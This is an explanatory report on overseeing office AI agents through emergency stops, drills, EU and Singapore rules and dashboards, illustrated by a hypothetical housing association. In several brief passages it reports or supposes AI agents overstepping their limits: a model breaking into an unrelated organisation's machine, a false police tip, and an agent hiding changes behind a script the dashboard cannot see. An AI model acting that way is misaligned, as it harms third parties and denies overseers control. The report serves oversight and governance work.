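The association might not get to decide when its agent stops. On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to Perez, the company could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. A housing association whose tenant agent ran only on Fable 5 would have been without the agent for nearly three weeks. In ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, Darren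 Guccione of Keeper Security expects such shutdowns to be riskier for smaller companies, which have less money to spread their work over several models.

### Drills and restarts

A stop control that nobody has tested may not work, and people may not use it even if it does. In February 2026, an escalator at a station near Boston trapped a man by his clothing. Perez reports that riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button, and he later died. The transit authority then ran a campaign to remind riders of the buttons. When the same escalator trapped another person in July, somebody stopped it within about two minutes. Two accidents are too few to prove that the campaign made the difference, but reminding people takes little effort.

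Homeland Security Newswire's *AI Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* recommends a "stand-down drill", in which an organisation orders an agent to stop and checks that it is inactive and has lost its access. The drill should include agents working together, because testing agents one at a time can miss what they do as a group.

A useful drill for the association might take two hours, twice a year. The technician gives the website agent a harmless task on the test copy that starts a sub-agent, queues a job and schedules another run for an hour later. A colleague who doesn't know when the fault will appear has to notice it and stop the agent. The technician then tries the old tokens on every system and waits to see whether the later run starts. The drill also measures the three times in the exposure formula, which are otherwise guesses. The detection time will probably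 be shorter than in a real incident, because the colleague is expecting a fault.

Most of the checking doesn't need another AI system. Lu observes that a program can check whether a process is still running without being able to do the agent's task.

Restarting an agent needs as much care as stopping it. If the technician just switches the website agent back on, it may find the wrong phone number in its saved notes and carry on from page 601. Lu requires a checked configuration and a review of any saved information the agent will reuse. The agent should also get new credentials. *Law at the Speed of AI* reports that NVIDIA's OpenShell, software that runs agents in a restricted environment, does this automatically and invalidates the old ones. For the first day after the restart, every change to the live website could require individual approval. The activity log should record who allowed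 the restart and what they checked.

### What products offer

Staufer and colleagues looked for stop controls in the public documentation of the 30 agents in their Index. Twenty had a documented way to pause or stop the agent. Four had none, even though they can run autonomously: Alibaba's MobileAgent, HubSpot Breeze, IBM watsonx and n8n. The other six fall into neither group. On some business platforms, the only options were to stop all of a customer's agents at once or withdraw the deployment.

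A product may have a stop control that its documentation doesn't mention, and a documented stop button may still leave queued jobs and tokens in place. The platforms that can only stop all agents at once can also delay the decision to stop one. If stopping the website agent also meant stopping the tenant agent on the night of a boiler failure, the technician would hesitate.

Suppliers have added controls since the Index's cutoff date. According to TechRadar's *CrowdStrike launches 'AI kill switch' it claims can stop rogue agents*, CrowdStrike's control shuts down an agent, prevents it from restarting on chosen computers and blocks its access to the company network. An authorised administrator has to trigger it, and an audit trail records each use. At launch it acted at the gateway that agents' traffic passes through, with control on the computers due later. Straiker, another security company,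 lets customers suspend a single agent or revoke its access to particular tools. These descriptions come from the sellers. Before buying, the association could ask for a demonstration that includes a queued job and a token that is valid for another hour.

### Is an emergency stop enough?

In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) doubt that people can reliably stop agents or undo their actions. A kill switch shuts a system down when certain events occur, but people often can't anticipate those events when an agent is in a new situation. A rollback returns a system to a safe state, which may not be possible after an irreversible action. Agents may also act too fast, and in numbers too large, for people to follow. Perez adds the case of an assistant that drifts away from its task through a series of reasonable steps, none of which would justify stopping it.

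Perez also tried to measure how often people stop harmful AI systems. Two language models classified incidents from a public database, and Perez settled the hard cases. In 972 of 1,213 incidents, about 80%, nothing stopped the system. Only 32 of the 241 stops came from a technical cutoff built into the system, and the rest were decisions by companies, courts and agencies.

This is weak evidence about office agents. The database collects things that went wrong, so it will miss many stops that worked quietly. Only about a tenth of the incidents involved systems that Perez counts as agentic, and many of those were vehicles and robots. The agentic systems were stopped more often than non-agentic tools, in 32% of cases compared with 18%. The argument of Gardhouse and colleagues has to be judged on its reasoning, and the best way to test it is to see which actions the usual replies can protect.

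Perez proposes delaying the irreversible part of an action by holding a transfer before settlement, keeping deleted data recoverable, or letting a message wait before it goes out. If the delay is longer than the time people need to detect a problem, decide what to do and stop the agent, they can still cancel every delayed action. If stopping the agent takes 20 minutes in total and the delay is 15, only the actions from the first five minutes become final, which is 150 actions at 30 a minute. The association could send the tenant agent's refunds to the bank at ten each morning. Brandt would then see about forty overnight refunds in the morning report while she could still cancel them, but the tenants would wait half a day for their money.

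Delaying an action doesn't help if nobody checks it during the delay. Anthropic took 72 days to discover the false tip to the Philadelphia police. Few useful actions can wait that long, and some, like the burst-main warning, can't wait at all.

A limit such as the €400 daily cap works without anyone watching. It also answers much of the objection about novel situations, because it can restrict amounts, rates or recipients even if nobody foresaw the fault. But it has to measure the size of actions as well as their number, or deleting a database will count as just one action. A spending limit also won't stop an agent that wrongly refuses poor Dutch speakers their €35, because refusing a payment spends nothing.

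Staged release means trying a change on a small scale first. If the website agent had changed ten pages and waited until somebody rang the new number, the other 590 would have been safe. The association could likewise try a new version of an agent in one building for two weeks before using it in all of them. This finds faults that show up early and often, but it will probably miss a fault that affects one tenant in a thousand.

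The association bought the agent for its speed, and each of these measures slows it down. Gardhouse and colleagues are right that oversight can undermine an agent's value. For refunds and web pages, though, the delay is only a few hours, which seems well worthwhile. The emergency stop then has to deal only with what gets past these measures.

Leaks of private information are the hardest to undo. Once an agent has emailed a tenant's medical details to the wrong person, stopping the agent or rolling back its actions can't make that person forget them. Rumman Chowdhury, a data scientist quoted in Zee News' *AI goes rogue?*, wants effective shutdown capabilities but objects that talk of a big off switch distracts from agents having tools and credentials they don't need. For example, removing the tenant agent's unused permission to read notes on disability adaptations would protect those notes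 better than an off switch could.

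## What do laws and official guidance require to be visible?

Removing the tenant agent's access to notes on disability adaptations may be legally required as well as a good idea. EU data protection law allows an organisation to use only the personal data it needs for its purpose, and the agent answered questions for a month without opening those notes.

No EU law specifically requires the housing association's other controls, such as its agent register, a clerk's approval of large refunds and rehearsals for stopping the website agent. Giving an agent even one new task could change that, because the strictest rules depend on what a system is for.

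### Which rules apply, and from when

The EU's AI Act distinguishes providers from deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has someone else develop it, and sells it or puts it into use under its own name. If the association rents its tenant agent, the supplier is the provider and the association is the deployer. If the IT technician builds the agent from a general-purpose model and puts it into use under the association's name, the association is probably both.

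Most of the Act's duties concern high-risk systems. Gardhouse and colleagues explain that a system can qualify as high-risk either because it is part of a regulated product or because its intended use falls within one of eight areas in the Act's Annex III, such as education or the administration of justice. The current tasks of the association's three agents are not on that list.

The high-risk rules should have started in August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. As of December 2026, the dates are:

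| Rule | Whom it binds | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | Organisations that use personal data, and their suppliers | 25 May 2018 |
| AI Act, Article 4: support AI literacy | Providers and deployers | 2 February 2025, with softer wording since 27 July 2026 |
| AI Act, Article 50: tell people they are dealing with an AI | Providers | 2 August 2026 |
| AI Act, Articles 12 and 14: build in logging and human oversight | Providers of high-risk systems | 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses; 2 August 2028 for regulated products |
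| AI Act, Article 26: oversee, monitor and keep logs | Deployers of high-risk systems | The same two dates |

The literacy duty already applies to the association, which must take measures to help the people who operate its agents understand them. It no longer has to ensure that those people reach a sufficient level of understanding. A sensible start would be to show the clerks ten refunds that the tenant agent got wrong.

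### Telling tenants that they are writing to an AI

*Art. 50 AI Act* requires providers to design systems that deal directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with an AI. The European Commission lists AI agents, chatbots and avatars among the systems this duty covers. The article makes an exception where a reasonably well-informed and observant person would find it obvious that they are dealing with an AI. An email signed "Tenant Services" would hardly make that obvious, so the tenant agent's messages need a line that identifies it as an AI.

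Article 50 has separate duties for deployers, which BSI, the British standards body, lists as covering deepfakes, AI-generated content on matters of public interest, emotion recognition and biometric categorisation. The public-interest duty could apply to the briefing agent if the association published its text on a new housing law. The association wouldn't have to label the text if a person had reviewed it and somebody took editorial responsibility, so it should record who did each. BSI also points out that the Commission's guidance on Article 50 isn't binding, and that only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the article means.

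The tenant learns very little about the agent from a label. IMDA advises deployers to explain what an agent may do and how it uses people's data, and to name a human contact for complaints. The contact is probably the most useful of these for the tenant who paid twice for her key.

### What the high-risk rules require

*Article 12* requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records must help people spot risks and substantial modifications, and help the deployer monitor the system. The article lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. These include the start and end of each use and the people who checked a match. Providers of other systems must work out which events matter. A trace like the one for the €35 refund would probably satisfy Article 12, although the article doesn't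 mention tool calls or sub-agents.

Human oversight also starts with the design. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, the people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to:

- understand its abilities and limits, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly;
- interpret its output, and stay aware that they may rely on it too much;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
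- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts in a safe state.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight measures to suit the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. It doesn't limit how many requests one person may review or require a test of whether reviewers catch mistakes. IMDA's advice to track override rates goes further than the Act.

The deployer then has to put these features to use. The European Commission's *Article 26* includes these duties:

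- Assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.
- Follow the provider's instructions and monitor how the system works.
- Suspend the system if it may present a risk as the Act defines it, and inform the provider or distributor and the authority.
- Report a serious incident immediately, first to the provider and then to the authorities.
- Keep the automatic logs for at least six months, as far as the deployer controls them.
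- Tell employees and their representatives before using the system at the workplace.
- Tell people when an Annex III system makes or helps make decisions about them.

A night technician who can disable an agent but knows nothing about the boiler would have the authority that Article 26 requires, but not the competence or support. IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, warns that an organisational chart doesn't prove oversight. It recommends recording the reviewer's name, what they may decide, what triggers an intervention and whom they should call.

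If a supplier hosts the agent and only the supplier controls the logs, Article 26 doesn't oblige the association to keep them, so the association's contract has to secure access. Six months may also be too short. Claude Opus 4.6 broke into an unrelated organisation's machine, and Anthropic published the case about eight months later. A deployer that deleted its logs after six months could have had nothing left to check. However, data protection law limits how long the association may keep logs, because many entries describe tenants.

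Banks and other financial institutions subject to EU rules on internal governance can meet the monitoring duty by following those rules. They keep the logs with the documents that financial law already requires.

### Data protection applies to agents now

The GDPR applies whenever an agent uses personal data, although it has no chapter on agents. The July amendment to the AI Act confirms that data protection law still applies alongside the Act. The association is the controller, because it decides why and how to use the tenants' data. A supplier that hosts the tenant agent is normally its processor, and may use the data only on the association's instructions and under a written contract.

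Telling an agent to use only relevant data may not be enough. IMDA describes a trial in which Google and Singapore's government tested agents that helped people apply for social assistance. In a significant number of cases, the agents included personal details that the application didn't need. Their recorded reasoning showed that they sometimes considered these details relevant, or presumed that they had to use everything they received. Withholding unnecessary data avoids this problem. IMDA also describes a payroll agent from the company Terminal 3 that receives only reference numbers and the reasons for any flags, while salaries and bank details stay in a separate secure environment. The tenant agent could likewise send the payment service a refund request for tenant 2071 without seeing her account number.

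Tenants have a right to a copy of the data the association holds about them, normally within a month. This can include entries in the activity log, so someone must be able to find one tenant's entries and remove other people's details from them. If the log can be searched only by date and agent, a single request could take days.

If the tenant agent emails a tenant's medical details to the wrong person, the association generally has 72 hours to inform the data protection authority. It must also tell the tenant if the risk to her is high. The 72 hours start when the association becomes aware of the breach, so if the agent sends the email on Friday evening and Ilse Brandt discovers it on Monday at 09.00, the deadline is Thursday at 09.00. In November 2025, the Commission proposed extending the limit to 96 hours and requiring reports to the authority only for high-risk breaches. The supplier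 must tell the association about a breach without undue delay, and the contract can set a limit in hours.

The association must also assess the risks in writing before it uses personal data in a way likely to put people at high risk. It should probably do this for the tenant agent, which is new technology that uses hundreds of people's rent accounts and messages, some of which mention illness. The assessment would be a good place to record which data the agent may read and why.

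The log also contains personal data. The association may need to keep proof of a refund for years under accounting rules, but it has little reason to keep a conversation about rubbish collection for as long. Separate retention periods for payments and messages would solve most of this problem. Board members also need a reason to read individual conversations beyond being accountable for the agent.

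### Singapore's voluntary framework

IMDA's framework is more specific about agents than either EU law. Version 1.5 appeared on 20 May 2026, with an update on 5 June, after feedback from more than 60 companies. Its four areas are:

- Assess the risks before deployment, and limit the agent's tools, access and autonomy.
- Make people meaningfully accountable, with defined responsibilities and approval at important points.
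- Use technical controls, tests and monitoring throughout the agent's life.
- Give the people who use or deal with the agent the information and training they need.

Like Reid and colleagues, IMDA recommends giving every agent a separate identity and recording whom it was acting for. It also recommends that a central system issue these identities and track each agent's permissions. IMDA advises deployers to log the riskiest activities first, such as payments and database changes, and to make sure nobody can delete the records of a failure. It says they should also decide which changes, such as a different model or a new tool, require a new review. Such a rule could have caught the tenant agent's extra work for the neighbouring estate.

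One of IMDA's case studies shows how a deployer might set the limits. Dayos, a software company, replaced its system for internal IT requests with an agent. The company scored each type of request by how severe a mistake would be, whether somebody could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent handles about 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer, and a reviewer checks a sample every two weeks. For another 30%, the agent proposes a solution that an engineer must approve. It doesn't handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes. Dayos reports saving $121,000 a year in licence fees but gives no error rates, so the case is better evidence that the method is workable than that it is safe.

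None of this is compulsory. MDDI's announcement of the first version, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), describes the framework as guidance that recommends measures. An association in the EU can borrow from the framework freely, and can make parts of it binding on a supplier by including them in the supplier's contract.

### The United States and financial regulators

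American work on agent identity is at an earlier stage. In February 2026, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked for comments on a concept paper about using existing identity and authorisation standards for software agents. The paper imposes no duties. In November 2025, the Monetary Authority of Singapore proposed guidelines under which financial institutions would keep an inventory of their AI, including agents, and assess the risk of each use.

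Two American states have binding rules on reporting incidents, but these apply to developers of the most advanced models. California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires developers to report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days of discovering it, or to alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives large developers 72 hours to report.

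California's definition mostly covers deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks, so the Medicare breach probably wouldn't have counted, and a wrong refund certainly wouldn't. The reports go to the state and are exempt from its public records law. If the association wants to hear about incidents involving the model behind its tenant agent, it has to ask for that in its contract.

### The rules applied to the three agents

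The table assumes that suppliers provide all three agents and that the association hasn't yet changed the website agent's access to the database.

| | Briefing agent | Tenant agent | Website agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools and data | Web search and a folder for drafts; public documents, some of which name people | Tenant records, payment service and email; rent accounts and messages | Website code and a command line; the whole database, through a password on the server |
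| Duties that bind now | AI literacy; data protection for the names; a label on public-interest text that nobody has reviewed | AI literacy; data protection; the supplier must make sure tenants know it is an AI | AI literacy; data protection, especially security |
| Records to keep | Who reviewed each published briefing | Risk assessment, supplier contract, refunds and data breaches | Security measures for the database, and data breaches |
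| Who must be able to see them | The authority that enforces the labelling rule | The data protection authority; each tenant, for her own data; the auditor, for refunds | The data protection authority |
| Only good practice | Register entry, full activity log and spending limit | Approval of large refunds, seeded tests and samples of refusals | Approval before publishing, staged release and stop drills |

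The website agent may carry more legal risk than the tenant agent, though a board would probably expect the opposite because the tenant agent deals with tenants all day. The website agent can read and delete every tenant's data, and nobody decided that it should. The GDPR requires security measures that suit the risk, and giving a web editor full rights to the database seems unlikely to meet that standard.

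The last row also needs some care because the GDPR rarely names the exact measure an organisation must use. The association may choose not to test its controls, for example, but after a leak the data protection authority could ask how it knew that they worked. IMDA describes one such test at the property company City Developments. Testers signed in to seven accounts with different access rights and used indirect questions to try to get information from four areas of the business. The association could run a similar test in an afternoon by writing to the tenant agent as one tenant and asking about another's rent.

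### If the tenant agent helps decide who gets a home

Suppose the association lets the tenant agent read applications for vacant flats and rank the applicants. Annex III doesn't list the letting of flats as such, so the answer depends on how the ranking works and for whom:

- If the agent assesses people's eligibility for housing assistance on behalf of a public authority, the system is probably high-risk, because Annex III covers essential public assistance and services.
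- If it judges whether applicants can afford the rent, it may be assessing their creditworthiness, which Annex III also covers.
- If it only sorts members by how long they have waited, it probably falls outside the list. An ordinary program could do that anyway.

The Act exempts some systems that perform only a narrow procedural task, such as checking whether a form is complete. The exemption doesn't cover systems that profile people, and ranking people by income and rent history would almost certainly count as profiling.

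Assuming the ranking is high-risk, the association's duties from 2 December 2027 would change as follows:

| | Answers questions and pays refunds | Ranks applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | The association decides who reviews what | People with competence, training, authority and support must oversee it |
| Logs | Kept as long as needed under data protection and accounting law | Kept for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise |
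| What people learn | They are writing to an AI | An AI system also helps decide on their application |
| Serious incident | Data breach rules, where personal data is involved | Immediate report to the provider, then the authority |
| Assessment before use | Data protection, if the risk is high | Fundamental rights too, if the association provides a public service or assesses creditworthiness |

The association also becomes the provider, with the provider's duties, if it uses an agent sold for answering questions for a high-risk purpose. It would then have to ensure that the system meets the requirements on logging and oversight, produce technical documentation and complete a conformity assessment, the formal check that a system complies. Under the July amendment, the original supplier must help with documentation, known faults and technical access, unless it clearly specified that customers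 must not turn its system into a high-risk one. Such a term could leave the association with duties it cannot fulfil. Buying a system designed for ranking applicants would be much safer.

Some duties would apply before December 2027. The GDPR already restricts decisions that software makes alone if they have legal or similarly significant effects. Where it allows them under a contract or with consent, people can ask for a human to step in and can contest the result. Having a clerk click "approve" may not avoid these rules. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself be such a decision if somebody else relies on it heavily. If the clerk gives the flat to the agent's first choice 99 times out of 100, the agent's ranking is in effect the decision.

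The association would also want to know whether the ranking disadvantages an ethnic group, which may require sensitive data that it normally can't use. The July amendment allows deployers to use such data in exceptional cases to detect and correct bias. They have to show that other data wouldn't work, protect the data strictly and delete it afterwards. This is optional for ordinary deployers, and the new article states that it creates no duty to look for bias.

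### Do rules for fixed systems fit agents?

Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the AI Act suits agents badly because it assumes that people can define a system's limits when they deploy it, that its risks stay fairly stable, and that responsibilities divide neatly between providers and deployers. They begin with an agent that Anthropic used to run an office vending machine. It sold metal cubes below cost, offered to deliver products in person and tried to contact the company's security team. A later version did better at Anthropic, but at the *Wall Street Journal* it lost more than $1,000, gave away a games console and ordered live fish.

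The losses were trivial, and a vending machine doesn't warrant a conformity assessment. But the failures came from a long series of actions, so they would be hard to catch with tests for accuracy or consistency. Gardhouse and colleagues make the same criticism of the Act's performance standards. They also argue that agents make it harder for deployers to learn what providers know. An association that can't obtain its supplier's logs has this problem.

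A deployer that took its duties under the Act seriously would notice much of what an agent did after its release. The Act's definition of an AI system covers "varying levels of autonomy" and systems that may adapt after deployment. Article 14 ties oversight to the level of autonomy, Article 12 requires logs that help people detect substantial modifications, and Article 26 requires monitoring for as long as the system is in use. The July amendment mentions "Agentic AI" only in a list of codes for the organisations that carry out conformity assessments, so that mention adds no duties for deployers.

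*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* takes a position between these two. It accepts logging as the right tool but argues that records of inputs, outputs and tool calls are insufficient when people and AI share the work. Many serious failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or oversight that nobody really exercised. For example, a log may record that a clerk approved a refund at 10.02 but not whether the clerk knew the bank account had changed. Technical standards could require such details without a new law.

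The criticism is strongest for agents that fall outside the high-risk rules altogether, and better logs can't help with those. The Act classifies systems mainly by their intended use, while IMDA starts from what an agent can reach, what it can change and whether somebody can undo the change. An agent that can delete a company's live database may be outside the EU's high-risk category because its purpose is to repair software. Classification by use is more practical in one way, since a buyer can usually tell before signing a contract whether a system will rank job applicants. Working out everything an agent can reach takes longer, as PocketOS discovered. But an association with three agents would find the dangerous one sooner by using IMDA's questions.

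Frequent changes also make it harder to tell when the rules start to apply to an agent. A high-risk system already on the market when the rules take effect will generally stay exempt until its design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The date of such a change is usually clear for a conventional program, but the tenant agent's instructions have reached version 23, and its supplier may replace the model several times a year. If every new model counted as a significant change, providers would be reassessing their agents constantly, but if none did, an agent could stay exempt after most of its parts had changed.

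Supervision is also divided. If one company develops both the model and the agent, the EU's AI Office generally supervises that company, while a national authority supervises the association. The data protection authority has its own powers over the tenants' records. An applicant who loses a flat because of a faulty ranking might have reason to complain to any of them. The log needed to explain the ranking may be on the supplier's servers.

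## What should each accountable person see on the dashboard?

The facts about the housing association's three agents sit in its register, its activity log, the payment service's records and its suppliers' systems. A dashboard gathers them on one screen. On Friday 4 December at 17.00, the chair of the board might see this:

| Agent | Owner | Status | Reach | Waiting approvals | Spending in December | Last incident | Stop control |
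|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Briefing agent | Jonas Maes, policy officer | Running | Public web pages and its own drafts | 0 | €38 of €200 | 19 November: cited a withdrawn draft law | Pause tested in October |
| Tenant agent | Ilse Brandt, head of tenant services | Waiting for a person | Every tenant's record and messages; refunds up to €200; email | 3, the oldest from 11.20 | €15 of €120 | 24 November: €45 to the wrong household, since repaid | Pause and payment cut-off tested in October |
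| Website agent | Nobody: Pieter Vos left on 30 November | Idle | The website and everything in the tenants' database | 0 | €40 of €300 | 17 November: wrong phone number on 600 pages, since corrected | Pause works; cutting off the database also hides tenants' rent balances |

Neither the tenant agent nor the briefing agent needs the board's attention, though a board member will probably look at one of them first. The tenant agent has three refund requests waiting, which the clerks can answer on Monday. The briefing agent has spent €38 when an even pace would be about €24, and Maes can find out what the extra €14 was spent on.

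The website agent needs action, although it is idle, within its budget and not waiting for anything. Nobody has been accountable for it since Monday, and it can delete every tenant's data. The technician can pause it but can't remove its database access without side effects. The chair should ask the managing director to keep the agent paused until it has an owner and the website has a more limited database account.

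The chair has to read across the row to see this, because no single cell looks alarming. The software could help by listing first any agent that has no owner and can do something irreversible. Each cell should also show on request when it was last updated, since an "idle" status from three days ago means little.

### The same records for four kinds of reader

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) divides oversight into three layers. In the real-time layer, someone corrects or halts individual outputs. In the systemic layer, someone looks at many outputs together and changes the system or how people use it. In the compliance layer, someone enforces rules and contracts. Roughly, the association's technician and clerks work in the first layer, the agents' owners in the second and the board in the third, while the tenants need a view of their own.

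| Reader | Questions the view must answer | How often they read it | What triggers an alert | What they can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator: the technician, and clerks for refunds | What is each agent doing? What is stuck? What would a stop leave running? | Throughout the day; on call at night | A failed task, no progress, a spending surge or an overdue approval | Technician: pause an agent or revoke its access. Clerk: approve or reject a refund |
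| Owner | What went wrong since yesterday? What did the limits let through? Is all the access still needed? | Ten minutes each morning | A wrong payment, a complaint, or a change to the model, tools or instructions | Change limits and instructions; allow a restart |
| Directors and elected members | Are results getting better or worse? Does every agent have an owner? What must we decide? | Managing director monthly; board quarterly | A serious incident, an agent without an owner, or a proposed new use | Approve or end a use, set the budget, order a stop |
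| Affected people | Is this an AI? What may it do? Who can put a mistake right? | Whenever the agent writes to them or affects a decision | A decision about them, or a leak of their data that puts them at high risk | Reach a person, contest the result, complain |

*Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations* (Schmitz, Rystrøm and Batzner, 2025) concludes from interviews with six German officials that technical teams and subject experts need separate tools. Non-technical officials usually struggle to translate technical measures into the ones their work requires. Brandt's view should therefore show "refunds paid to the wrong household", and the technician's should show the error rate for each tool.

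An owner also should not see too much detail. In the workshops described in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), people had to oversee an AI that graded tests, and most began by grading all the tests themselves. If Brandt opens all 214 of the month's refunds, she is doing the clerks' old job. Her morning page could instead show that the agent paid seven refunds yesterday, a clerk rejected one, and nobody changed the instructions.

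The board needs trends, but small numbers can suggest a trend that isn't there. Suppose the association checks 60 refunds each quarter and finds one error in the third quarter and three in the fourth. A chart would show errors tripling, but if the four errors had fallen at random between two equal samples, a split at least this uneven would occur about 62% of the time. The page should include this figure, or the board may spend its twenty minutes discussing chance variation.

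The board's time would be better used on the decisions reserved to it. In January, it might have to decide whether the tenant agent may rank applicants for flats. The page should show the proposal next to the agent's record so far, the managing director's recommendation and the date the permission would end.

For the tenants, the dashboard shrinks to a notice:

> An AI agent wrote this message. It can read your rent account and your messages, and it can refund mistaken charges. If it has made a mistake, or you would rather deal with a person, you can phone Tenant Services or reply "person". Somebody will answer within two working days.

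*When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) points out that a trace can be technically complete for developers yet inaccessible to the person affected. A tenant who contests a refusal should therefore get the facts of her case in plain language, such as the two charges the agent compared and the rule it applied.

### Should ordinary members see everything?

One good reason to show the association's members a lot is that they elect its board and their rents pay for its mistakes. Experience from online communities provides another. In *Constitutional agents for online governance*, Schneider describes Social.coop, a social media server that its members govern democratically. Its technical team is supposed to carry out the members' decisions, but sometimes does so very slowly or not at all. Schneider sees a general tendency for power to drift towards people who can administer the servers, or to those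 who employ them.

Whoever sets up the dashboard decides what it measures, and a board of retired teachers and bus drivers may never notice that a column is missing. If several hundred members read the same page, someone is more likely to ask about the missing column.

They still shouldn't see everything. The logs contain their neighbours' arrears and illnesses, and some rules stop working once people know them. Schneider warns that when rules are clear, somebody will find a way to violate their spirit for private gain. The association can safely publish its €50 limit for automatic refunds, because the software checks the association's own accounts for a double charge, which a tenant can't invent. It should be more careful with the rule that holds a refund when the bank account has changed in the past 30 days, because a thief who knew about it would wait until day 31.

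A sensible members' page would describe each agent's purpose, owner and reach in plain words, and list the quarterly figures, every serious incident and the board's decisions with reasons. An auditor bound by confidentiality could compare this page with the underlying records and tell the members whether it is accurate. The members would have to trust the auditor, and the association would have to pay for perhaps a day's work each quarter.

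Members also need some power to act on what they read. Schneider imagines AI agents that run online communities according to a written constitution, and suggests that a supermajority of members could override an agent. The association could let a tenth of its members put an agent on the agenda of a members' meeting, which could end its use. Staff keep the pause button because this process would be far too slow for an emergency.

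Schneider's essay draws on experience and doesn't test the idea. A server run by volunteers with small stipends also differs from a landlord with employees and contracts. Schneider also suspects that using AI in governance just shifts people's effort to managing the bots. Most members have little time for that, so their page should be short enough to read while waiting for a bus.

### Do dashboards improve oversight?

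There is some evidence that a dashboard helps people keep track of several agents, but much less that it helps them catch mistakes.

The most useful recent test is in *ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave 16 developers at their own company two small software projects, each with six jobs to hand out to coding agents in 20 minutes. Each developer did one project with ordinary tools and the other with a system that planned the work, kept logs and showed every agent on a dashboard. A card blinked yellow when an agent needed an answer.

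| | Ordinary tools | With the dashboard system |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs completed, out of 6 | 4.19 | 5.69 |
| Most agents running at once | 2.31 | 3.25 |
| "I noticed when agents finished or needed me", out of 7 | 3.63 | 6.19 |
| Mental effort of tracking agents, out of 7 | 4.63 | 2.75 |
| Feeling of control, out of 7 | 3.94 | 4.31 |
| Success in redirecting an agent, out of 7 | 3.94 | 4.13 |

Developers completed 63% more jobs per minute with the system. The differences in the last two rows were not statistically significant, so developers noticed more but did not clearly feel better able to act on it. The gains can't all be credited to the dashboard, because the system also planned the work. Neither set-up required the developers to review the agents' code, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether they would have caught a serious fault. One participant preferred the ordinary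 tools partly because the system left them "not thinking as hard".

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues did check the results in an earlier experiment, the first of their three studies. They had 12 people supervise an agent on three web tasks at once, with a tab for each task. Ten of the 12 attempts to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium ended with a wrong answer. Five of ten attempts to collect a set of recipes were also wrong, as was one of nine attempts to put a pizza in a shopping basket. The researchers chose tasks that sometimes caused errors and didn't compare this with supervising one task at a time, so the results can't show how much multitasking contributed to the errors. They do show that people can have every step on screen and still accept a wrong answer.

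People who try dashboards tend to like them. In *Agent Behavior Mining* (Vu, Körner and colleagues, 2026), 18 practitioners used four agents in a simulated coffee shop and then explored four views of what the agents had done. Afterward, 83% of them reported at least a moderate improvement in transparency, and 72% found the information helpful. The researchers, who work at the software company SAP, say they didn't measure the quality of anyone's decisions.

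Brandt's page should still include the view that 78% of the practitioners chose as the most valuable, which groups similar requests by the steps the agent took. In the coffee shop, it showed that an agent estimated the preparation time for 13 orders but skipped this step for 4 similar ones. At the association, it could help Brandt check whether the tenant agent asks for bank statements more often when tenants write in poor Dutch.

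Other proposals have had less testing. *Toward Safe and Responsible AI Agents* (Cheng, Cheng and Siu, 2026) presents a prototype with charts of agents' states, how often people intervene and how much human involvement the work needs. A user can click on a chart and ask a language model to explain it. A board member using such a tool should also be able to open the figures behind each explanation. The paper reports no user study. Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis, which helped to clarify responsibilities. The framework defines effective oversight by whether harm falls, but these exercises didn't measure that.

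Dhanorkar and Passi found little research on how people oversee AI in real-world settings, and 12 of their 17 interviewees worked for one company. The officials whom Schmitz and colleagues interviewed said that oversight starts with an event, such as a new project or a new kind of data, and mostly ends once somebody approves it. A dashboard in such an agency might have no regular reader. Six people recruited through an AI course can't represent the German civil service, but the problem seems likely to exist elsewhere.

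None of these studies tested a dashboard with elected board members or tenants, or compared an organisation's incident counts before and after it installed one. The association could run a small test itself by giving its five board members a copy of last quarter's page with one planted problem, such as an agent without an owner, and seeing how many find it.

### When every light is green

When every light on the dashboard is green, it may mean only that the known agents passed the checks someone chose to include. If an unregistered agent had access to the association's mailbox, the dashboard would still show three out of three agents under control. *AGL-1* (2026), a proposal for governing AI in companies, includes inventory coverage in the minimum evidence an organisation should have. Coverage is the share of all agents that appear in the register, which is hard to calculate because nobody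 knows the total.

An organisation with many agents can estimate how many it has missed by comparing two separate searches. Suppose a network search finds 80 agents and a staff survey finds 60, with 40 on both lists, making 100 different agents in total. The survey found half of the 80 agents on the network list, so if it finds half of all agents, there are about 120 and both searches missed about 20. The estimate will be too low if agents that are hard to find in one search are also hard to find in the other. The method also requires a second search, and with three agents the numbers are too small to be useful. The association can instead print the date of its last search under the table, along with the places it didn't look.

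Registered agents can also do things the dashboard doesn't show. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) describes a strict system that logs every action before allowing it, but says the system can't detect what an agent does under the identity of a script or a person. If the website agent writes a script that runs at midnight, the dashboard may show the agent as idle while the script changes pages. A nightly comparison with the website's own records, like the one for refunds, would reveal this, but somebody would have to investigate every mismatch.

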